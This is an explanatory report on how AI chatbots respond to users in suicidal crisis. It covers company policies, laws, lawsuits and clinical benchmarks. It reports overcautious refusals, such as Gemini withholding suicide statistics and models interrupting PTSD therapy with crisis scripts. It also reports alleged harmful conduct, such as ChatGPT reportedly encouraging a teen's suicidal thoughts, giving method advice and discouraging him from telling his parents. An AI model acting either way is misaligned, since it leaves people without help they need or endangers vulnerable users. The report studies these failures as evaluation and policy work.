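Chatbots can overdo disclaimers too. Gemini 3.7 Flash acknowledged its limits in nine out of ten replies after a refusal but rarely asked whether the user was safe. Only limits that affect what the person should do next are worth mentioning, as when the chatbot tells Sam that it can't check on him and someone else should. Warm wording could also encourage dependence, even when every sentence is true.

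### When it isn't a crisis

People often mention death without being in danger. Someone writes that a spreadsheet makes them want to die, a widow says she wants to be with her husband again, a novelist needs a farewell letter, or a student needs the national suicide rate. Slang makes it even harder to tell who is in danger. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) cites an article on terms such as "menty b" (a mental breakdown) and "grippy socks" (a stay in a psychiatric hospital), which people use both jokingly and seriously.

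An unnecessary refusal leaves the person without an answer and may teach them not to raise the subject again, whereas an unnecessary question does little harm. In a 2025 RAND study that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, Gemini wouldn't give the number of Americans who die by suicide each year. ChatGPT declined to name good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, which is close to refusing to make a referral it should have made.

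The reply should depend on what else the person has said:

- **Dark humour.** The spreadsheet needs fixing. If the same person has spent an hour describing how hopeless they feel, the joke deserves a question.
- **Research.** The student should get the figure. A crisis number underneath does no harm but shouldn't replace the answer.
- **Fiction.** The chatbot can help with the character's letter and ask about the writer if the details sound autobiographical. The Jed Foundation wants AI to withhold information about methods in role play and hypotheticals too, and a scene rarely needs it.
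- **Grief.** The widow may be expressing ordinary longing or passive ideation. The chatbot should first acknowledge her loss, then ask gently but clearly whether she has thought about ending her life.

A user's history can distort these judgements. *FirstAidBench*, a small public benchmark based on Mental Health First Aid and ASIST, tests whether models treat ordinary messages as crises after learning that someone has had mental health problems. Higher scores mean fewer false alarms. GPT-5.4 scored 15% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29%, although both were good at spotting late-stage suicidal planning hidden in routine tasks (93% and 98%). DeepSeek V3.2 scored 81% on avoiding false alarms but 56% on spotting hidden planning. These results suggest a trade-off, but two other models scored zero on both tests, so a model can also be bad at telling ordinary messages from crises. The benchmark's developer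 calls it a starting point that needs clinical experts, and newer models have since replaced most of those it tested.

Tests that include only people in crisis would miss this kind of error. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, avoided the problem by including some simulated users with no suicide risk.

Even real distress may not call for a crisis response if it is part of the person's treatment. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for PTSD, patients deliberately return to a traumatic memory and stay with it. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, gave four models 250 scenarios from this therapy. The models were nearly perfect at acknowledging feelings, but they interrupted the exercise with grounding techniques, false reassurance or crisis numbers. When other language models rated the responses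 for therapeutic appropriateness, three of the four models scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 at the highest severity.

Suhas and colleagues attribute this caution to safety training. Some of the caution is defensible, because a chatbot can't see whether a therapist is supervising, and someone alone at home who is reliving an assault may need the grounding that would disrupt the exercise. The chatbot could ask whether the person is doing this with a therapist, and whether they want to continue or stop.

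## What do AI companies do now, and what does the law require?

Its maker's rules and the software around the model help determine whether a chatbot keeps talking to someone like Sam, the invented user who wrote at one in the morning. Companies publish some of these rules, and a few governments now require crisis protocols by law.

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the companies' public policies as of February 2026 for a Partnership on AI workshop, held on 5 and 6 March at OpenAI's offices in New York. More than 50 people came, including staff from AI companies, clinicians, researchers and people who had been suicidal. Participants could repeat what they heard but not say who said it, because competition and legal worries make companies reluctant to share what they do.

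### What the companies tell their models to do

The table combines that comparison with newer documents from OpenAI. The rows for Google, Meta and xAI describe their systems as of February 2026, and the information in Anthropic's row is no more recent. Companies revise these systems often, so some details may have changed.

| Company | What triggers a response | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
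| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Signs of risk in one message, over a long conversation or across several conversations | A sympathetic reply, sometimes a grounding exercise, and local crisis services; the conversation continues |
| Anthropic (Claude) | A classifier (software that sorts messages) for suicide and self-harm | A banner with crisis services; Claude can keep replying |
| Google (Gemini) | A prompt that a filter rates as probably about suicide or self-harm | Crisis services instead of a continued conversation |
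| Meta (Llama models) | A classifier called Llama Guard, if the developer of an app turns it on | Whatever the developer chooses, such as a blocked reply or a banner |
| xAI (Grok) | A usage policy that classes self-harm as a "critical harm" | Crisis services, though reportedly not every time |

The most detailed of these rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, the model should acknowledge the person's feelings, avoid judgement and unrealistic reassurance, and point out what the person is already doing well. WHO's PFA guide gives helpers much the same advice. The model should also avoid diagnosing anyone or recommending a particular treatment, and it "should never change or quit the conversation", which rules out the hard stop.

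The document includes an example of a good reply to an American who says they might kill themselves. The reply acknowledges their pain, suggests contacting someone they trust, and lists two crisis services. OpenAI marks three other replies as violations. One says the assistant isn't a therapist and gives a phone number, one says life has many great things in it, and one changes the subject.

All three deserve to fail, but the approved reply also falls short of what a gatekeeper would do. It lists whom to call "if you're in immediate danger" but doesn't ask the person whether they are, or anything else. A gatekeeper would ask whether the person means to act tonight and whether anyone is with them.

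The *Model Spec* also ranks its rules by authority. The supportive style is a user-level default, which users and developers of apps built on the model can change. The rule against undermining someone's relationships with other people is at the root level, so neither users nor developers can override it.

OpenAI has also changed how it detects risk. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason longer before replying, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry a warning sign from one conversation into a later one. If someone writes on Monday that they want to die and on Thursday asks a question that would otherwise look harmless, the note lets the model connect the two. The company keeps the notes for a limited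 time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The notes give the model some history that chatbots usually lack, but they also leave OpenAI with a brief record that the person was suicidal.

When Anthropic's classifier detects a possible crisis, a banner gives the user a crisis number while the model continues the conversation in its own words. Anthropic also runs automated audits for sycophancy, including whether Claude agrees with a user's hopeless thoughts. Google's policy, as Saltz and Leibowicz describe it, is closer to stopping the conversation. Yet the Gemini model that Nepal and colleagues tested outside the consumer app kept replying after the user repeatedly refused help, so the underlying model will continue if no filter stops it.

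Meta's row covers models that other companies build into their own products. A distressed person using one of those products can't easily find out whether its developer turned on the classifier.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, isn't in the comparison. It took a different approach with children, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. Ending these chats removes the risk of a bad reply to a suicidal fifteen-year-old on the site, but the child may go to another chatbot.

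### How they choose crisis services, and who advised them

To offer people a local crisis line, a company mainly needs a well-maintained list. OpenAI's August 2025 *Helping people when they need it most* says the company had begun localising services in the United States and Europe. Its 2026 *Our commitment to community safety* says ChatGPT shows localised services and, in the most serious cases, directs people to emergency help. Anthropic gets the services in its banner from ThroughLine, a company that keeps a checked directory covering more than 170 countries.

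Chatbots' replies can still differ a lot. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce several replies to requests about suicide methods. One lists services in the US, Canada and Britain and links to an international directory. Another is a one-sentence refusal with a link to the International Association for Suicide Prevention. A user in Nairobi could find a local number through either link, but would have to search for it.

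Clinicians have advised on many of these features. OpenAI says that more than 170 mental health experts helped improve ChatGPT's responses to distress, and that its network includes more than 260 doctors in 60 countries. Psychiatrists and psychologists from that network helped decide when the software should write a safety summary and how long the model should use it. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes the rules for teenagers, to which the American Psychological Association contributed. Under these rules, ChatGPT urges a teenager at imminent risk to contact emergency services or a crisis line. Anthropic partners with the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP).

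Specific rules are harder to trace to a clinical method. The mental health section of the *Model Spec* doesn't name PFA, the C-SSRS or any other framework. PFA also includes the grounding exercises that OpenAI emphasises, though not as a treatment for suicidal thoughts. They may still help a suicidal person who is also panicking. Experts' involvement is a good sign, but outsiders can't check whether the company followed their advice or what evidence the advice was based on.

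### When the company tells somebody else

Beyond what they show on the user's screen, companies can escalate a conversation by bringing in another person. As of February 2026, some sent human reviewers conversations about an imminent threat, but Saltz and Leibowicz knew of none that called the police about self-harm or connected users directly to a human helper.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might tell the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer self-harm cases, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". The following month, Altman described an exception for users under 18. If one was suicidal, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm.

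Parents who link their account to a teenager's can now receive an alert if ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. Since May 2026 adults have had a voluntary version called Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains how it works:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. It also suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.
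3. Trained reviewers read the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. The message includes nothing the user wrote.

This resembles the part of a safety plan that lists people to tell. It is also a partial warm handover, since someone who knows the user learns that they need help. OpenAI says it is not an emergency service, and an hour is a long time for someone who is about to act. In Sam's case, helping him wake his flatmate would be much faster.

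Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025, and her death illustrates the case for escalation. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know how bad things were. Months after her death, the friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of these conversations.

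ChatGPT recommended 988 to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained human. The recommendation left her to make that connection herself, whereas an alert to her mother would not have depended on Rottenberg making a call.

Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, but it is hard to know, because many people hide suicidal thoughts without a chatbot. Reiley also described the main argument against escalation in an August 2025 essay for The New York Times. She suggested that her daughter may have held back from her therapist for fear of being committed to hospital, and that telling a chatbot had fewer consequences. If chatbots started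 reporting people, someone in Rottenberg's position might not tell even ChatGPT.

American health privacy law protects a therapist's notes, but Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbot conversations have no equivalent protection. Users often don't know how long a company keeps what they write, who reads it, or whether the company will use it to train a future model. Human review makes alerts more accurate, but it also means a stranger reads the conversation.

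Even a good test for suicidal intent would mostly flag people who have none, so false alarms matter too. OpenAI's reviewers should remove many of these errors, but the company warns that a notification may not reflect what the person is experiencing. An alert to someone the user chose is much easier to justify than active rescue, because a mistaken message to a friend usually leads to an awkward phone call, while a mistaken police visit can do serious harm. Alerts to parents are harder to judge, because a teenager may be in distress about something that isn't safe to discuss at home.

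Making Trusted Contact voluntary answers much of the privacy objection, but the feature may then miss the people who most need it. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer set up a new account, and ChatGPT didn't mention the feature. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

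Clinicians who spoke to NPR had mixed views. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, said that people in her peer support groups had asked for a feature like this, which they could set up while thinking clearly. But they already talk to others about being suicidal. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubted that a chatbot could persuade someone who feels like a burden to name a contact. Rottenberg had told nobody, so she might well have left the setting blank. Wilcox would offer the feature to all users before any emergency, which seems the simplest improvement.

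### What the law requires

The *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, hosted on a Virginia legislature website, argues that governments should not wait for companies to act. It cites the experience with social media, where voluntary commitments largely failed to prevent harm and a lack of public data delayed any response.

The table compares five sets of rules, and the Chinese row describes a draft.

| Law | Who it covers | Crisis protocol | Must suicidal ideation be measured with evidence-based methods? | Enforcement |
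|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (in force January 2026) | Operators of "companion chatbots", meaning human-like systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Prevent suicide and self-harm content; refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service; publish the protocol | Yes | People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
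| New York, AI companion law (in force November 2025) | Operators of AI companions that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm; refer users to a crisis service | No | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| EU, AI Act | Companies that provide or use AI systems | None; the Act bans AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social situation in ways likely to cause significant harm | No | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices |
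| UK, Online Safety Act (as passed in 2023) | Search services, and services where users share content with each other | None for chatbots; services must deal with illegal content that encourages suicide and protect children from content that promotes it | No | Ofcom, the regulator, can fine up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| China, draft rules (December 2025) | Providers of human-like chatbots | A human takes over if a user explicitly talks of suicide or self-harm, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | No | Regulators can order changes or suspend a service |

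The two American laws were written with companion apps in mind, but they may also cover general chatbots. California exempts a bot used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT remembers users and many people confide in it, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it can't meet social needs. New York's definition is narrower. It covers systems designed to simulate a relationship, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT isn't designed to do that.

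Neither law requires a chatbot to handle the conversation well, so one that replied to every mention of suicide with a crisis number and then stopped could probably comply with both. Clinicians criticise that practice, and it goes against OpenAI's own rules. California's duty to prevent suicide-related content may even lead a cautious company to make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicidal thoughts, since discussing them gives it more chances to say something wrong.

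The California law is unusual in requiring "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't name one. The C-SSRS is an obvious candidate, but it involves asking people questions, whereas companies mostly use software to scan what users write. A company could test its software by asking a sample of users the C-SSRS questions and comparing their answers with what the software had detected, although it would then be asking people about suicide with no nurse there to respond.

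From July 2027, operators must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This count will rise if a company makes its filter more sensitive, even if no more users are suicidal. It also won't show how many people contacted the service, or whether that helped them.

Illinois chose another approach in August 2025, when it banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The ban clearly applies to an app advertised as a therapist, but less clearly to a general chatbot that a user has asked to act as one, as Rottenberg did.

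In Europe the rules are more general. The EU's AI Act would be relevant if a chatbot manipulated a vulnerable person, but it has no rule for what a company must do when a user says they want to die. The British law, as passed, covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what they write, but a purely private conversation could fall outside it.

China's draft is the only one of the five that requires a human to step in. It would also require minors and elderly users to give an emergency contact when they register, which would cover people who would never turn on an optional setting. But it gives users much less control over who finds out, and a company with millions of users would need a large trained staff to take over conversations at any hour.

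A company that operates in many jurisdictions has to reconcile these demands. Partnership on AI lists this among the industry's open problems, and adds that some legal mandates may contradict each other or lack supporting evidence. The Californian and Chinese approaches, for example, could conflict, because California asks companies to refer people to help and report anonymous figures, while China would have them tell a relative.

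### What the lawsuits allege

Families are also asking courts to decide what companies owe a suicidal user. The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, advised him on methods and discouraged him from telling his parents, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*.

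OpenAI called his death tragic but denied responsibility. In a court filing that November, it argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still say harmful things in between. The number of referrals therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT's other replies were safe.

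At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated Raine's case with others against OpenAI so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product that reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, from lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, says the cases concern GPT-4o, an older model.

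OpenAI responded in February by asking people to reserve judgement, because early filings often leave out relevant facts. The request is in the company's interest, but it is also fair, since a complaint presents one side's selection from what may be thousands of messages.

The proceeding was still at an early stage in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) also lists Microsoft as a defendant. The plaintiffs will have to show that ChatGPT contributed to each death, which is difficult for the same reason it is hard to tell whether crisis lines prevent suicide. People who are already suicidal are more likely to confide in a chatbot, so a death after months of conversation doesn't by itself prove that the conversation caused it. Messages in which a chatbot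 supplied a method or argued against telling a parent would be much stronger evidence.

In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

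On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight complaints share long identical passages and that many of their claims echo earlier ones against Meta. Florida had already sued, and a federal judge sent its case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). State lawsuits can rest on consumer protection law, as Florida's does, so a state may not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death.

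Character.AI has faced similar claims for longer. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into a harmful relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot was to blame. Pennsylvania has since sued Character.AI, alleging that some of its bots posed as licensed medical professionals, Axios reported in May 2026. The US Federal Trade Commission has also asked Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, Snap and xAI how they protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots.

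## How well do chatbots meet clinical standards in tests?

To find out how chatbots usually respond, beyond the individual cases described in lawsuits, researchers send many of them similar messages and grade the replies against what clinicians would want. The results can look contradictory. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores above 96 out of 100 for conversations that involve some danger. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, found that the median model met only 71.4% of its standard.

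### How DistressBench works

DistressBench comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. It contains 718 conversations in English, and licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each. The conversations cover 23 kinds of situation, including suicide planning, the aftermath of an attempt, self-injury, psychosis and grief. The user writes one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the rest.

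Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of things that a good reply would do or avoid. Most rubrics have about ten criteria, and a clinician gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 according to how much it matters in that conversation. The score for a reply is the weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria:

S = Σ wᵢℓᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. A shortened, invented rubric for Sam, the user who wrote at one in the morning, might look like this:

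| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a crisis line | 18 | Yes |
| Helps him get away from what he might use | 15 | No |
| Acknowledges his pain without agreeing that things are hopeless | 12 | Yes |
| Says that it isn't a clinician | 5 | No |

The reply earns 18 + 12 = 30 of a possible 50 points, or 60%. Every model goes through each conversation three times, and the three scores are averaged. If the chatbot's other two attempts scored 60% and 90%, its score for Sam would be 70%. Its overall score is the average across all 718 conversations. A blank reply scores zero. In the longer conversations, the model writes all of its own replies, but only the last one is scored.

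Three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judge whether a reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides. Rein and colleagues compared all 455 possible panels of three from 15 candidates and chose the one that agreed best with clinicians on 75 of the conversations. The panel's agreement with individual clinicians had a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.64 among the clinicians themselves, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote reduces the effect of any one judge's unusual verdicts, so the higher score doesn't mean the panel is more expert than the clinicians.

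### What it found

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first among the 25 models, with 88.4%. Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, came last with 41.2%, mostly because it often failed to detect that the user was in crisis. The clinicians' own sample replies scored 98.7%. They wrote them while looking at the rubric, so the score shows that the criteria can be met but doesn't show that a counsellor would do as well in a live chat.

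Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in only 2.3%. The ranking is less precise than it looks, because 14 of the 25 models fall into two groups of seven, and the test couldn't reliably distinguish the models within each group.

The results for the seven dimensions are more useful than the totals:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
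|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identify the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give usable sources of help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate, with steps that reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| State that it is no substitute for professional care | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models rarely lecture people or suggest something dangerous, but they are much less reliable at helping someone calm down or get through the next hour. Several scored above 85% for compassion but below 50% for de-escalation. In the ASIST trial, too, crisis line counsellors who had received the training were no warmer than those who hadn't, but they made more use of what callers told them, and their callers did better.

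The very low figure for disclaimers matters less. A chatbot that told Sam in every message that it wasn't a clinician would score well on this dimension, but the repetition would be tiresome. A model first drafted the rubrics, under instructions to include a disclaimer criterion in each one, and clinicians later cut these criteria to about 5% of the total weight. Leaving them out raises most models' scores by a few points and doesn't change their ranking.

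Models scored about the same whether the user was thinking about suicide, planning it, acting on it or recovering afterwards (70.0% to 71.9%). A good crisis worker would be most careful with someone who had begun to act. Models scored lowest on non-suicidal self-injury, at 62.8%.

Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter had stopped it. The filter blocked 34.2% of attempts in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% in conversations about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have given these blank replies full marks.

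### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

In *DistressBench*, the final reply met every criterion for recognising the distress in 36,337 attempts across all the models. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), the reply missed at least one specified action for connecting the person with help. The share was 15.9% for Muse Spark 1.2 and 69.6% for Llama 4 Maverick.

It would be easy to read this as a third of suicidal users getting no help, which is wrong. The researchers took a random sample of 200 of these incomplete conversations and looked at what the user had actually received:

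| In the 200 sampled conversations | Share |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere | 77.0% |
| Nothing adequate to the risk the user had expressed | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

Most of the gap is therefore incomplete or generic advice, such as suggesting the user see a professional when the clinician wanted a particular service or safety step. The 8% is the worrying part because, if the sample is representative, about 3% of the recognised conversations left the user without adequate help.

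The scoring rule also inflates the gap. In 25 of the 120 sampled conversations with several turns, the model had offered a route to help earlier but didn't repeat it in its final reply. Suppose a chatbot gives Sam the 988 number in its second reply, then asks in its third whether he has moved to another room. The third reply can fail for not mentioning a crisis line, even though Sam can still see the number in the conversation. Rein and colleagues defend the rule because clinicians' grades fit it better than the alternative, but they acknowledge telling the clinicians to grade only the final reply.

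To test why models leave these things out, the researchers showed 22 of them their own replies beside replies that met a criterion they had missed. For 85% of the lost criterion weight, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when told what the criterion was, but hadn't chosen that reply as the better one to send. So most omissions don't come from an inability to see what is missing. The models may have poor judgement about what helps a suicidal person, or some criteria may ask for more than a good reply needs, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

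### Reasons for caution about the ranking

The paper doesn't mention that Meta, whose Muse models took the first three places, holds a large stake in Scale AI. The most lenient of the three judges is also a Meta model. The researchers checked their judges for favouritism. When they removed the Meta judge, Muse Spark 1.2 lost 6.9 points, slightly less than the 7.6 points that models from unconnected companies lost. A different panel with no Meta model produced the same top five in the same order. These checks are reassuring about the grading, but they can't show whether Meta had trained its models on similar material from Scale.

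Length is a more serious problem for the winner, Muse Spark 1.2, whose median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, and the model drops from first place to seventh after a statistical adjustment for length. Rein and colleagues think the adjustment may be too harsh, because a crisis line and a safety plan take up space. But someone in the middle of a panic attack may not read 747 words. A model can therefore score high on DistressBench while breaking the rule about keeping messages short.

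The user's messages are also fixed in advance. If the chatbot asks whether Sam is alone, his next message is whatever the clinician already wrote, which may not answer the question. The researchers checked a sample of conversations to make sure the next message remained plausible, but a model still gains little from asking a good question.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drafted the rubrics from clinicians' notes. Clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the 4,613 drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own, which makes the use of a model less of a weakness. The rubrics are written as if every user were in the United States, so a model could score well and still give a useless phone number to someone in Nairobi.

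It is also unclear how closely the score tracks clinicians' overall judgment of a reply. Clinicians were asked whether they would send each of 492 replies. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for those they wouldn't. The difference is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies to send (a kappa of about 0.05), although they could agree on whether a reply included a crisis line.

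### Tests in which the user answers back

Other researchers have a second language model play the user, so that the conversation can develop. The best-known example is VERA-MH, which Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe as a test of safety rather than effectiveness. Clinicians helped to design 100 imaginary users, of whom 30% are at high risk of suicide, 30% at medium risk, 30% at low risk and 10% at none. Each has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns. A judge model then works through as many as 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about whether the chatbot:

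- noticed possible suicide risk;
- asked about it directly;
- guided the user to human care;
- was supportive without endorsing suicidal thinking;
- was honest about the limits of AI.

For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians graded 90 conversations with three since-replaced chatbot models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and a GPT-4o judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The clinicians judged that the chatbot had overlooked a sign of risk in only 1.5% of ratings, but in 53.3% they judged that it had failed to check whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. A nurse using the C-SSRS screener asks about suicidal thoughts within the first two questions.

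The agreement figure doesn't show how sharply clinicians disagreed in some cases. The most common disagreement was one clinician seeing best practice where another saw a high potential for harm. Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' writing at only 2.9 out of 5. The judge missed 15% to 23% of the cases that clinicians considered potentially harmful, depending on the model used as the judge.

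K-Bench uses 200 imaginary patients and conversations of up to 20 turns. It covers domestic violence and substance misuse as well as suicide and self-harm. Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models in 125 configurations, which varied the instructions and the amount of reasoning. Telling a model to behave more like a therapist raised its score on handling risk by only 0.11 points on average, although some weak models gained much more. Extra reasoning did not improve results on average.

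The high totals on K-Bench come mainly from dimensions on which almost every model does well, such as supportive conversation and ethical reasoning. K-Bench also tests how well models explore risk, which means finding out how serious and immediate the danger is and what might protect the person. Scores on this dimension averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. The weakest models could therefore sound kind throughout a conversation without finding out whether the person was about to act.

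A third test, mPACT, comes from the company Mpathic. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and Mpathic used them to test six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score. GeekWire reports that GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but wasn't always proactive enough, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with obvious signs of risk and worse with subtle early ones. All six did worst on eating disorders, which users often describe as dieting or self-discipline.

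These tests mostly cover general-purpose models. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compares them with companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. The companion apps averaged 15.1 warning signs per trial and the general-purpose models 5.0. A model's good test results may therefore be a poor guide to how an app built on it performs.

### Ratings of replies to single messages

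The first version of Arnaiz-Rodriguez's six-category study used 2,046 messages and rated three models' replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. The study attributes the differences between models more to their developers' safety work than to model size or whether the code is open. This fits the DistressBench results, in which Meta made both the best and the worst model.

Most rubrics assume an answer to the question of whether a chatbot should keep talking to someone in crisis, but two studies considered it directly. Sentio University, which trains therapists, studied six models in *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* Only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited the user to continue, and Sentio left open whether that was good. More conversation might support someone until a human could help, but stopping and insisting on a referral might be more responsible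 for software that can't keep anyone safe. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, a later paper by clinicians from Sentio and UL Research Institutes, a safety science organisation, leans towards continuing because withdrawal may leave people feeling dismissed and discourage them from seeking help. Neither study measured what users did next.

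In a widely quoted 2025 study that is now mainly of historical interest, McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, which produced 9,000 replies. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the least risky questions directly, and that no chatbot directly answered the most risky ones. For questions in between, whether the chatbots answered directly had little relation to the level of risk. The study measured whether a chatbot answered but not the quality of its reply, so a cold refusal and a sympathetic referral could count the same.

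Vowels and colleagues also cite earlier studies, including a 2025 audit of mental health chatbots by Pichowicz and colleagues, in which chatbots responded inconsistently, misjudged severity or missed the context. They see their own results as substantial progress. Longer conversations, which give a model more chances to detect a problem, may explain part of the improvement, but the newer models do seem better at recognising a crisis.

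Chatbots can also improve on one behaviour while getting worse at another. Nepal and colleagues compared five chatbots with their immediate predecessors, using scripted users who kept refusing help. Every newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner, and the two OpenAI models kept recommending it for only about half as long as their predecessors. A test that ended after the first reply would have missed this decline, because nearly all the chatbots passed at that point.

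### Why the verdicts differ

| Test | The user's side | What earns a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues (DistressBench) | Fixed messages, usually one or three | A final reply that meets most of a clinician's list |
| Vowels and colleagues (K-Bench) | A model playing a patient, up to 20 turns | Recognising and exploring risk while staying supportive |
| Belli and colleagues (VERA-MH) | A model playing a user, up to 30 turns | No failure on a list of safety questions |
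| Axios on mPACT | Role plays by clinicians, 10 to 15 turns | Detecting, interpreting and responding as a clinician would |
| Nepal and colleagues | A script that refuses help up to ten times | No single score; counts how long referrals continue |
| HealthDay on the 30 questions | One question | No single score; counts direct answers |

Claude Fable 5, for example, had the highest score for handling risk in K-Bench but came 16th of 25 in DistressBench. Some of the difference comes from the blank replies. Counting only the replies it wrote would raise its DistressBench score from 69.4% to 75.3%, enough for about seventh place. Someone using the ordinary Claude app might never encounter the filter.

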